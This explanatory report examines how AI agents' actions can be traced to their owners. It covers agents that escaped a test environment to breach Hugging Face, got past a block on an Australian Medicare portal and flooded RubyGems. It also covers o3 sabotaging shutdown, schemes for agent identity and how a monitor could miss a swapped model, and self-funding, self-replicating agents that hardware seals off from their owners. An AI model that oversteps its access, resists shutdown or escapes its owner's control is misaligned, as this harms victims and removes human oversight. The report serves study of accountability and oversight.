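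Shambaugh contrasted this with an error by the news site Ars Technica, which published quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had invented. The site retracted the article and its reporter apologised. Readers knew which reporter and publication to hold responsible. Neither Shambaugh nor the other maintainers could put that kind of pressure on Rathbun's owner.

### When one company owns the agents and holds the logs

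Attribution should be much easier when a company runs its own models on its own systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were involved in three incidents between May and July 2026. They uploaded a large number of software packages to RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby programming language. They gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. They also broke into Hugging Face after escaping a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

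| Case | Date of the act (2026) | Date of attribution (2026) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | 11 February | About 17 February, to an anonymous owner | The owner's statement on the agent's blog |
| RubyGems | 11–12 May, with some earlier and later uploads | 11 September, by outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement afterwards | Package names, resemblance to an earlier OpenAI incident, then OpenAI's own review |
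| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August, by OpenAI, which told the government on 10 September | OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI with Hugging Face's help | Matching credentials, a server name and an account that both companies had found |

OpenAI was both owner and model provider in all three of its cases. Attribution came after nine days for Hugging Face, 54 days for Medicare and four months for RubyGems.

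### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. In its disclosure, listed in the AI Incident Database, it said an autonomous AI agent drove the attack from start to finish. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

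OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI's August technical report explains how the company discovered its own role. On 19 July, its security software flagged unusual use of credentials inside its research systems. The agents had triggered the alert through actions against OpenAI's own systems that were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

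While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff examined an account that the agents had used on an outside storage service. They found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

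This is strong evidence because two companies found the same traces from different starting points. Finding it depended partly on luck, since the alert that started OpenAI's inquiry was about something else.

An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company conceded some of these warning signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

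### The Medicare portal

The Australian government did not know that an OpenAI agent had got around a block on a Medicare web portal until OpenAI told it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was researching public spending on medicine when it was blocked from some information on the portal. It got past the block and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

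OpenAI discovered the incident during a wider review it began after the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI took 30 days to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and sent the notice to a mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. Services Australia informed the country's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time.

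A victim can't start tracing an act it hasn't noticed. For 84 days, the Australian government relied on OpenAI to find the breach in its records and report it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

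### RubyGems

RubyGems noticed the attack on its registry at once but saw only a mass of junk packages from new accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) quotes Marty Haught, a board member of the non-profit Ruby Central, who called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". RubyGems stopped new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 packages. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose, because the packages mostly collected documents that British local councils had already published.

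In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) argued four months after the attack that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They examined the public packages and spoke to the RubyGems team, but had no access to OpenAI's logs. They dated the first upload by an OpenAI agent to 5 May and counted over 2,000 submissions on 11 and 12 May. A commercial detector of AI-generated text rated the packages they tested as entirely machine-written. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen listed "oai" as the author, and one listed a Gmail address that began with "openai".

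None of this would be conclusive by itself. A detector can't show whose agent wrote a package, and anyone can put a company's initials in a package name, perhaps to shift the blame. The similarity to another incident is more persuasive. A week earlier, the same three researchers and a fourth colleague had reported that agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the RubyGems agents had accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents and used the same retrieval methods. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also found this similarity the most convincing evidence.

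OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it said that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet" for benign tasks and to retrieve public information. The statement leaves out the most serious allegation. Kitts and colleagues say the agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a flaw that was unknown at the time, though they don't know whether the attempt succeeded.

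### Why the logs did not give quick answers

The three delays had different causes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had logs of the attack but did not link them to it until an alert and a victim's disclosure gave staff something to match them against. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the act by reviewing old activity, and most of the delay in finding it came before that review was under way. OpenAI then waited a month to tell the government.

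The reason for the RubyGems delay is less clear. The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison sees two explanations and considers both bad. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its logs, even after the later incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The review may also not yet have reached the activity from May. OpenAI's statement doesn't give the date it found the link, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

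Logs of this kind can be enormous, and the agents' activity may look harmless unless someone knows what to search for. A request for council documents resembles an ordinary research task. The packages on RubyGems looked like an attack, but RubyGems could not search OpenAI's records. If the two had exchanged account names, server names and timestamps early on, the search might have been shorter, as it was with Hugging Face.

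The company that holds the logs can decide how much outsiders see. OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The RubyGems uploads and the Medicare breach both happened before that period. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of what its agents were trying to do in those two cases, much as Shambaugh depends on an anonymous owner's account of MJ Rathbun. Unlike that owner, OpenAI is known to regulators and courts, which can demand its records.

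## Would identifiers and registries make agents attributable?

Shambaugh and RubyGems each had to deal with an agent's actions before anyone could identify its owner. A registry would record the owner in advance and give the agent an identifier to show wherever it acts. But the registry's operator would have to decide what one identifier covers, because an owner can copy, split or alter an agent in seconds.

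### What counts as one agent?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) introduces the problem with an imagined case from 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that authorised one of the connections. The paper asks how many AI actors the story contains.

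A registry could count each model, running copy, set of memory and instruction files, or line of copies as one agent, but each choice has a drawback. Thousands of unrelated owners may use the same model. A running copy may last only minutes. Memory files change whenever the agent writes to them, and a line of copies can come to include agents that do very different work.

Suppose an owner copies an OpenClaw agent's entire workspace, memory included, onto three more machines. The owner leaves copy A alone and switches copy B to another company's model. Copy C rewrites its own SOUL.md. MJ Rathbun's setup allowed both changes.

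| Rule for "the same agent" | Result |
|---|---|
| Same model | The original, A and C are one agent, and B is another |
| Same running copy | Four agents |
| Same instruction files | The original, A and B are one agent, and C is another |
| Same memory and instructions | One agent at the moment of copying, four once each has written its own notes |
| Same line of copies | One agent |
| Same responsible person | All four lead to the same owner |
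| Same goals | Depends on what each copy pursues, with C the likeliest to differ |

The best rule depends on what the identifier is for. A victim who wants compensation needs to know who the owner is, and it hardly matters which copy acted. A platform that bans the original will achieve little if A keeps running, so it needs to know about all the copies. A customer who trusted the original because of its past work may want a warning that B now runs on a different model.

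### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues call the link from an AI system's action to a responsible person "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. "Thick" identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the right unit.

They explain why the units must be defined by goals with an example about identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content whenever either one succeeds, Anna can accept the punishment while Betty carries on. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and one in the second.

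Copies of an AI agent raise the same difficulty. An agent and its copy might both want a job done and not care which of them does it, or each might want to do it itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. The change of wording is weak support for this, since the new prompt also warned the model that it would never run again.

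Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough, because penalties on owners cannot prevent most harm. An owner may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or hard to find. Even a solvent owner who takes reasonable care may be unable to predict what an agent will do, because its goals come from a mixture of training, prompts and memory that nobody fully controls. Checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They compare this to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart, but never the employee, for an employee's murderous rampage. The employee knows the plan and can most easily stop, so the law needs a way to influence the employee directly.

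The comparison works only if an agent changes its behaviour when it stands to lose something. Arbel and colleagues say they need no assumption about feelings, only about behaviour, and have put online a simulation in which models' choices shift with the legal penalties. But a model that responds to a fine described in its prompt may not keep track of one over weeks of unattended work. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested rarely pursued a plan unless told to. The case for thick identity therefore applies mainly to more capable agents.

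### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. It would have legal personality, so it could hold property and be sued in its own name.

A person would set up an A-corp by registering it and disclosing who owns it. The AI system managing it would receive a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign its actions. The registry would publish a matching public key that anyone could use to check those signatures. The managing system could also issue tokens with narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. Every action signed with the key or a valid token would count as the A-corp's. If the original agent and its three copies all signed for the same A-corp, nobody would need to decide whether they were one agent or four.

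Under the A-corp proposal, thick identity should follow from the A-corp's need for money and computing power. A manager that shares the key with a system that has different goals may lose those resources, so it has a reason to be careful. A-corps that choose badly should run out of money, leaving those whose parts work towards the same goals. This economic prediction can't be tested yet because no A-corps exist.

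The link to an owner doesn't depend on that prediction, but it can fail when an agent doesn't sign its actions. Under the proposal, an action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. A bank can require a signature before it accepts a payment, but an agent that breaks into a network or insults a stranger doesn't need to sign anything, so its victim might have no certificate to trace.

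### Credentials that link an agent to a person

Other designs build on the way people already log in to websites. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password, and OpenID Connect adds information about who logged in. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth was designed for cases where a person is present to consent and one program then uses one service. An unattended agent acts long after its owner consented and may call several services in a chain. Without changes to OAuth, the agent either reuses its owner's token, so the two look the same, or holds a key with very broad permissions. Either way, it is hard to establish afterwards who did what.

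*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a separate token for the agent. The owner logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent and issues the token, which a service can check with the provider. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) makes a similar proposal, but its token also records who delegated the authority, each further delegation, and the purpose and limits of the delegation. The agent can also supply evidence about itself, and a service may reject the agent if that evidence fails a check.

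A valid token proves that the holder of a particular account authorised the agent to do certain things. It leads to a real name only if the identity provider checked one. It also can't show who prompted a particular act. When Ash spread a false accusation for a researcher posing as its owner, a token would have pointed to the real owner. If the token is stored in the workspace, all four copies in the example carry it, so a service can't tell which of them acted.

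OAuth and OpenID Connect are already the dominant standards of their kind, which should make it easier to adopt extensions for agents. But those extensions are still proposals, and open platforms such as Moltbook have required much less than the proposals would.

### ERC-8004, a registry on public blockchains

ERC-8004, launched on 29 January 2026, is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. To register an agent, someone uses a blockchain wallet to create a numbered digital token. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and lists internet addresses for reaching it. A second registry holds scores from the agent's clients. A third is meant for independent checks of the agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the main networks by 13 May.

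An entry proves that the holder of a certain wallet controls it, but doesn't prove that an agent exists, which model the agent uses or who holds the wallet. The owner can also transfer the token to someone else. Since the scores are attached to the agent's number, a buyer would seem to acquire the agent's reputation too. The owner of the four copies in the example could register them all under one entry or give each its own.

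Xiong and colleagues counted about 173,000 registrations in the registry across Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, another network compatible with Ethereum, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one service address, or roughly 12,000 agents in all. The paper describes these addresses as "live" in one place and "declared" in another, so the number of working agents may be lower. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the registered agents, partly because some platforms register agents in bulk.

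*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity. It argues that an agent's identity should link its owner, service address, model or software version, control of a wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. An ERC-8004 entry reliably establishes only control of a wallet. The rest depends on what the owner chooses to declare and on scores from clients.

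The registry's reputation scores are a poor guide. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can rate them from another wallet. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at $0.0027 to $0.055, depending on the network. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. When they removed those reviewers' scores, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum. Scores also measure different things, such as uptime or success rate, so their average may mean little.

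### A fingerprint for the model and its behaviour

Login tokens and wallet entries do not show whether an agent still runs the model it started with. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes four layers of identity to address this.

The agent has an identifier derived from its public key, so only the holder of the private key can sign as that agent. It also has a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights (its internal numbers). In practice, the hash changes if anyone alters the weights. The agent's behavioural record includes measures such as response time and how often it refuses requests. The owner signs a credential that lets the agent do particular things for a limited period.

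In the worked example, A, B and C would each need a new key to count as separate agents. If the owner copied the private key along with the other files, all four could sign as the same agent. The original, A and C would share a model hash, and B would have a different one. The scheme would detect C's new SOUL.md only if its record of the agent's configuration included that file.

A verifier can't recompute the hash while the agent is running, because the scheme keeps the weights private. It looks instead for a change in behaviour and raises an alert when

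|observed value − usual value| > τ

where τ is the tolerance. Ramil and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. They set τ at three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 is 80 away from normal and triggers an alert, whereas 230 would pass. A slow network can therefore cause a false alarm, and a substitute model that behaves much like the old one can escape notice.

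The scheme doesn't fit OpenClaw well. Many owners rent a model from a provider and never see its weights, so the provider would have to supply the hash. An owner who regularly switches between providers, as Rathbun's did, would have to keep updating the record or put up with repeated alerts.

Ramil and colleagues also rely on registration fees to deter people from creating huge numbers of agents. Evidence from ERC-8004 suggests that fees alone won't be enough. More than 13,000 agents registered on Ethereum on the first day, and nearly half of all entries there came from batch transactions.

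An owner who signs for an agent can't easily deny having authorised it, but the signature is tied to a key, and the person who holds the key may use a pseudonym. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't force a pseudonymous owner to pay beyond any money locked up in advance. They describe how developers could build the scheme from existing software and identity standards, but report no deployment.

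### Owners who do not want to be found

The owners whom victims most need to identify have the strongest reasons to avoid all of these systems. Arbel and colleagues accept this objection to voluntary registration. They expect even careful owners to prefer untraceable agents, since any agent might expose its owner to legal action.

Market pressure won't solve the problem either. People harmed by an agent often didn't choose to deal with it. Some agents may present false credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are serving. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to carry registered credentials when they take economically significant actions, and to require businesses and platforms to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused.

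Such a rule could work where an agent needs something from a company that can refuse to provide it. If GitHub had required a credential, Rathbun's owner would have had to register, use a false identity or run the experiment elsewhere. The rule might help even more with owners who aren't hiding. If RubyGems had required credentials from new accounts, OpenAI's agents would have had to identify themselves or get around the check. RubyGems might then have known within hours whom to call, instead of waiting four months.

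The harder task is to recognise an agent that has no credential. Arbel and colleagues say that people acting for themselves would face no new checks, but an unregistered agent could then pose as a person. Moltbook had the reverse problem, people posing as agents, and its maths puzzle couldn't stop them. To stop agents from posing as people, a platform would probably have to verify its human users as well.

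An agent might also use someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or its registered owner might be a front. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is speculative fiction about a 2035 rule that every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner. An agent complies by buying identity credentials on a grey market and hiring people to pass biometric checks for it, so the registry shows a verified owner whom nobody can arrange to meet. No agent is known to have done this, but a human owner could already pay someone else to register in their place. In the story, each stricter check requires another registrar, notary or court, and makes a convincing false identity more valuable.

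A duty on platforms also does little on a public blockchain, where an agent can send money to another wallet without any company's approval.

### What mandatory checks would cost

A register of agents and their owners would be sensitive because it could reveal who was behind an anonymous political account or a piece of unpopular research. It could also leak, as Moltbook's database did.

Arbel and colleagues suggest hiding the owner's name from the people an agent deals with. They compare this to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card and the bank reveals the customer's name only when the law requires it. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and record changes of ownership publicly. If anyone could look up the owner from the A-corp's number, the credential would protect very little, so the card comparison works only if the public can see the keys while the owners'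 names stay sealed.

Behavioural records create another privacy problem. Ramil and colleagues warn that competitors could use an agent's response times and decisions to work out a private trading strategy. They suggest cryptographic proofs that would show an agent meets a standard without revealing the underlying data, but only as an optional addition.

Mandatory checks would also make platforms less open. A student with a harmless hobby agent might have to hand over identity documents, and people without accepted documents might be shut out. A small volunteer-run site would need to check credentials or risk liability, and might find it simpler to ban agents. Large platforms could more easily afford the checks.

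Arbel and colleagues mention a lighter version that covers only higher-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would exempt most hobbyists and small sites. It would probably also not have covered MJ Rathbun, whose owner needed only a blog and a GitHub account.

Even an honest entry can go out of date. In Hu and Fangting's story, an owner dies and the agent keeps trading, because a key still works after its holder's death. A registry could require owners to renew their entries every few months, provided the agent couldn't do it for them, and platforms could refuse agents whose entries had lapsed. But an agent that earned its own money on a network without gatekeepers could keep running without renewal.

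## Can an agent pay for itself and keep running without its owner?

Most unattended agents stop when someone stops paying for them. An agent with its own income could keep running after its owner lost interest or disappeared. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call such an agent self-sovereign. They say no agent fully qualifies yet, but they expect one soon because the separate technologies it needs are already in use.

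Qu and colleagues' definition of a "self-sovereign" agent has four parts. The agent works without real-time human oversight, and it obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down. It also changes its methods when conditions change. An agent can meet this definition and still serve someone else's purposes. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets a permanent goal, such as survival or steady income, and that the agent changes only how it pursues that goal.

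### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing power from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, spend it and cover its costs from income | Whoever controls its machine or accounts shuts it down, whatever its balance |
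| 3. Replication-persistent | Continue through copies on other machines | Others remove copies faster than new ones start, or its methods stop working |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and adopt changes to its own methods and code | No single party, if everything works as described |

An ordinary OpenClaw agent is at level 1, however long it runs unattended, because its owner pays for the model. An agent does not have to reach the levels in order. Without earning anything, OpenClaw agents can already rewrite their own instruction files, which is a simple form of the self-modification at level 4.

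### When income covers costs

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue is at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_op

R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is the average revenue it can expect. C_op is the total cost over the same period:

C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

These terms stand for model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the cost of failed attempts.

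Qu and colleagues cite a figure for revenue and another for cost. One developer reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. A week has 168 hours, so the model would cost $168:

$200 − $168 = $32

The remaining $32 would have to pay for hosting, tools, fees and failed runs. Both figures are self-reported and come from different systems, so no agent is known to have made even this small margin. One week's revenue is also a poor guide to expected revenue, since a platform might remove 2,000 automated posts the following week.

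However, the calculation is based on a model that runs all the time. An agent that worked 40 hours a week would pay only $40 for the model, though it might also earn less. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could support itself even if it were profitable only in one narrow field or only part of the time.

The condition also leaves out savings. An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money in a bad month if it has no reserve, while one that received a large gift can keep running for years while losing money every week.

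### When copies outlast removals

For level 3, Qu and colleagues use a second condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start, and λ_takedown is the rate at which others remove them. If three copies start each week and two are removed, the group grows by one a week. This comparison defines persistence but does not predict that any agent will achieve it. Qu and colleagues report neither rate for a real agent.

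The second condition depends on the first, because a loss-making agent that copies itself adds to its bills and runs out of money sooner. Average rates can also hide a shared weakness, since copies that use the same model provider or wallet could all stop on the same day.

The developer's remaining influence depends partly on how the copies hold their money. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps its earnings, the developer gives up both control and profit. With one shared wallet, the developer can stop the copies from spending by withdrawing the funds. As a compromise, each copy can keep enough for its own running costs and pay part of its surplus into a wallet it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first. If they are right, many early self-funding agents will leave a record of payments to someone who profits from them.

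### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is often cited as an AI that became rich by itself. The researcher Andy Ayrey made it by further training an open Llama model on conversations with a version of Claude Opus. It became known for absurd and provocative posts on X. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that Truth Terminal independently secured $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and issued a cryptocurrency, GOAT, whose total value peaked at $1 billion in December 2024.

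People play a larger role in other accounts. According to the introduction to Agnew's interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, traders created and promoted GOAT in response to the posts. Truth Terminal's share of the tokens came to be worth over a million dollars. Ayrey told Agnew that he chose among branches of the model's output and picked out the parts that mattered.

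Similarly, *setting your pet rock free*, by the AI company Nous Research, says that a person had to copy the model's replies to X or manage its credentials, so outsiders could not check which acts came from the model. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, a weaker source, says that the chatbot could not create tokens or trade. It also quotes a 2024 post in which Ayrey said he managed the wallet and planned to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity.

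Truth Terminal's writing attracted a great deal of money, but the money came from gifts and speculation, and Ayrey controlled both the wallet and the model. Qu and colleagues cite it as a partial self-sovereign agent, but by their own levels it is much closer to level 1 than to level 2.

### Survival and extinction on Spore.fun

Spore.fun was a more serious attempt to remove people from the process. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out trusted execution environments, launched it on 25 December 2024. Each agent issued a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency with no purpose beyond speculation, and was meant to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with small random changes to its settings. If the coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy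 itself.

The $500,000 was the price of one token multiplied by the maximum number of tokens that could exist, rather than income. A few enthusiastic buyers could push the figure that high while spending far less.

Hu and Rong studied the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, examined blockchain records and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. They counted thirteen descendants of the original agent: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen had stopped running. The original was still running, its tokens had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

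The wallet balance doesn't show whether the agent covered its costs, because Hu and Rong do not report its regular income or what it paid for computing. Qu and colleagues point out that such projects mostly rely on meme coins alone, so a change in a platform's policy could end their income.

One threat came from traders or bots, called "snipers", that watched the agents' public wallets and bought up new coins as soon as they appeared. This left little for ordinary buyers and drained money from the new agent. Hu and Rong say that snipers wiped out the first generation, but the original agent survived, so they may mean its first attempts to produce offspring.

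The developers responded with a hasty patch that spread the money across seven possible launches and kept the one with the least sniping. Legitimate buyers complained that this was unfair. A later version launched coins at random, abandoned any that attracted suspicious buying, and published a coin's address only when the buying looked normal. The developers designed these defences, so the agents did not show the independent adaptation that level 4 requires, although Hu and Rong describe this as an evolutionary arms race.

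People also influenced the agents in other ways. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held a parent agent's tokens voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. Trolls repeated an insult until it filled an agent's memory and the agent began to echo it. The developers could also end any agent with a "kill switch". Phala nevertheless advertises that the project's agents "evolve without human intervention".

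Two second-generation agents, Adam and Eve, had identical code but responded differently when a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted no features for human interaction, whereas Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then drew up different rules for their descendants. Hu and Rong attribute the agents' different responses to their separate memories. But a language model can also give different answers to the same prompt by chance, and one pair of agents is too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

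### Can agents earn money by working?

Truth Terminal and the Spore.fun agents got their money from people's interest in their tokens. An agent could also do paid work, and the Remote Labor Index measures how well agents do it. The index uses 240 projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, 3D modelling, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project was worth $632.60 and took a person 28.9 hours, while the medians were $200 and 11.5 hours.

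When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, the figure Qu and colleagues cite. By July 2026 the best result had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model, Claude Fable 5.

These results allow a rough test of whether an agent could cover its costs. For each model, the table compares the success rate multiplied by the average project value with the most the testers let the agent spend on a project.

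| Model | Success rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

If every attempt used its full budget, only Opus 4.8 would make a profit, of about $3. The real costs were probably lower, because the testers set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. The income figures are also uncertain, because they assume that successful projects had average value, and a few expensive projects raise that average. On a typical $200 project, Fable 5 could expect to earn only about $32 per attempt.

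An agent in business for itself would also have to find customers, agree prices and deal with complaints. The index doesn't test this because it leaves out projects that need direct contact with clients. Few clients would keep hiring an agent whose work failed five times out of six.

The agent could take only the jobs it does well, but it would need to know which those are. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The testers also found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

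Newer models have done well on a different test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the regular work of the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The score measures how much of a marking scheme the work satisfied, so it doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks to a professional standard. In an earlier attempt in February, AI failed every task one Epoch researcher tried to hand over.

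Running a business takes more than finishing a series of tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They concluded that high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tests' tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

*What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) describes an older experiment that came closer to a working company. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University staffed a simulated software firm with agents, and the best one completed 24% of its assigned tasks. Current models would probably do much better. But the agents in that firm received their work from someone else, whereas a self-funding agent would have to decide what to sell and keep finding buyers.

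Qu and colleagues identify two more obstacles, which are that small errors can build up over a long job and that an agent that changes its own methods may lose abilities it had. They also note that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and running costs together. Better models and lower prices are making self-funding more plausible, but there is much better evidence on whether agents can complete work than on whether they can make a profit.

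### What wallets and sealed hardware take away from the owner

With a cryptocurrency wallet, an agent can hold money without relying on its owner's bank account. A bank account needs a customer the bank can identify, which an agent can't be, but a blockchain wallet needs only a private key. Some services, including the model reseller OpenRouter, accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can buy model calls without a bank card.

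A wallet alone does not make an agent independent, because the owner may have a copy of its key or be able to read it from the agent's machine. A trusted execution environment can prevent this, because the processor isolates the program's memory so that even an administrator can't alter it or read a key created there.

The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement that contains a fingerprint of the program. Anyone can compare the fingerprint with the published code to check that the expected program is running. An attestation is much better evidence that nobody is secretly using an agent's account than posting times are. It can't rule out human influence, because a person can still send the agent messages.

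In a 2024 experiment, members of Nous Research and the Teleport/Flashbots team gave a sealed agent called tee_hee_he exclusive control of an X account and an Ethereum wallet. The agent posted every 30 minutes. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) notes that no developer could act as the agent during the run. The program was designed to release the account credentials after seven days so that a person could take over. Before then, the developers could still stop the agent by switching off the one machine it ran on.

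The owner's powers depend on the combination of wallet, hardware and host.

| Set-up | Can the owner change the agent? | Can the owner take its money? | Can the owner stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine that the owner controls | Yes | Yes, with a copy of the key | Yes |
| Sealed program on a machine that the owner controls | Only if the program allows it | Only if the program allows it | Yes, by cutting the power |
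| Sealed program on another party's machine, paid from the agent's wallet | Only if the program allows it | Only if the program allows it | Only through a built-in stop command or with someone else's help |

An owner can still stop an agent running in sealed hardware if its program allows it, as the developers of Spore.fun's agents could. An owner who loses control by sealing an agent has therefore usually chosen to, by leaving out a stop command or a way to recover the keys. The main exceptions would be a programming error or a lost password. If the code is public, anyone can check whether it includes a way to intervene.

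Using sealed hardware still requires trusting people outside it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that cloud companies often check the hardware themselves and issue their own signed assurance, which customers have to trust because they can't verify the hardware independently. Tee_hee_he also sent its model requests to OpenRouter, outside the sealed area, and relied on that company to run the right model.

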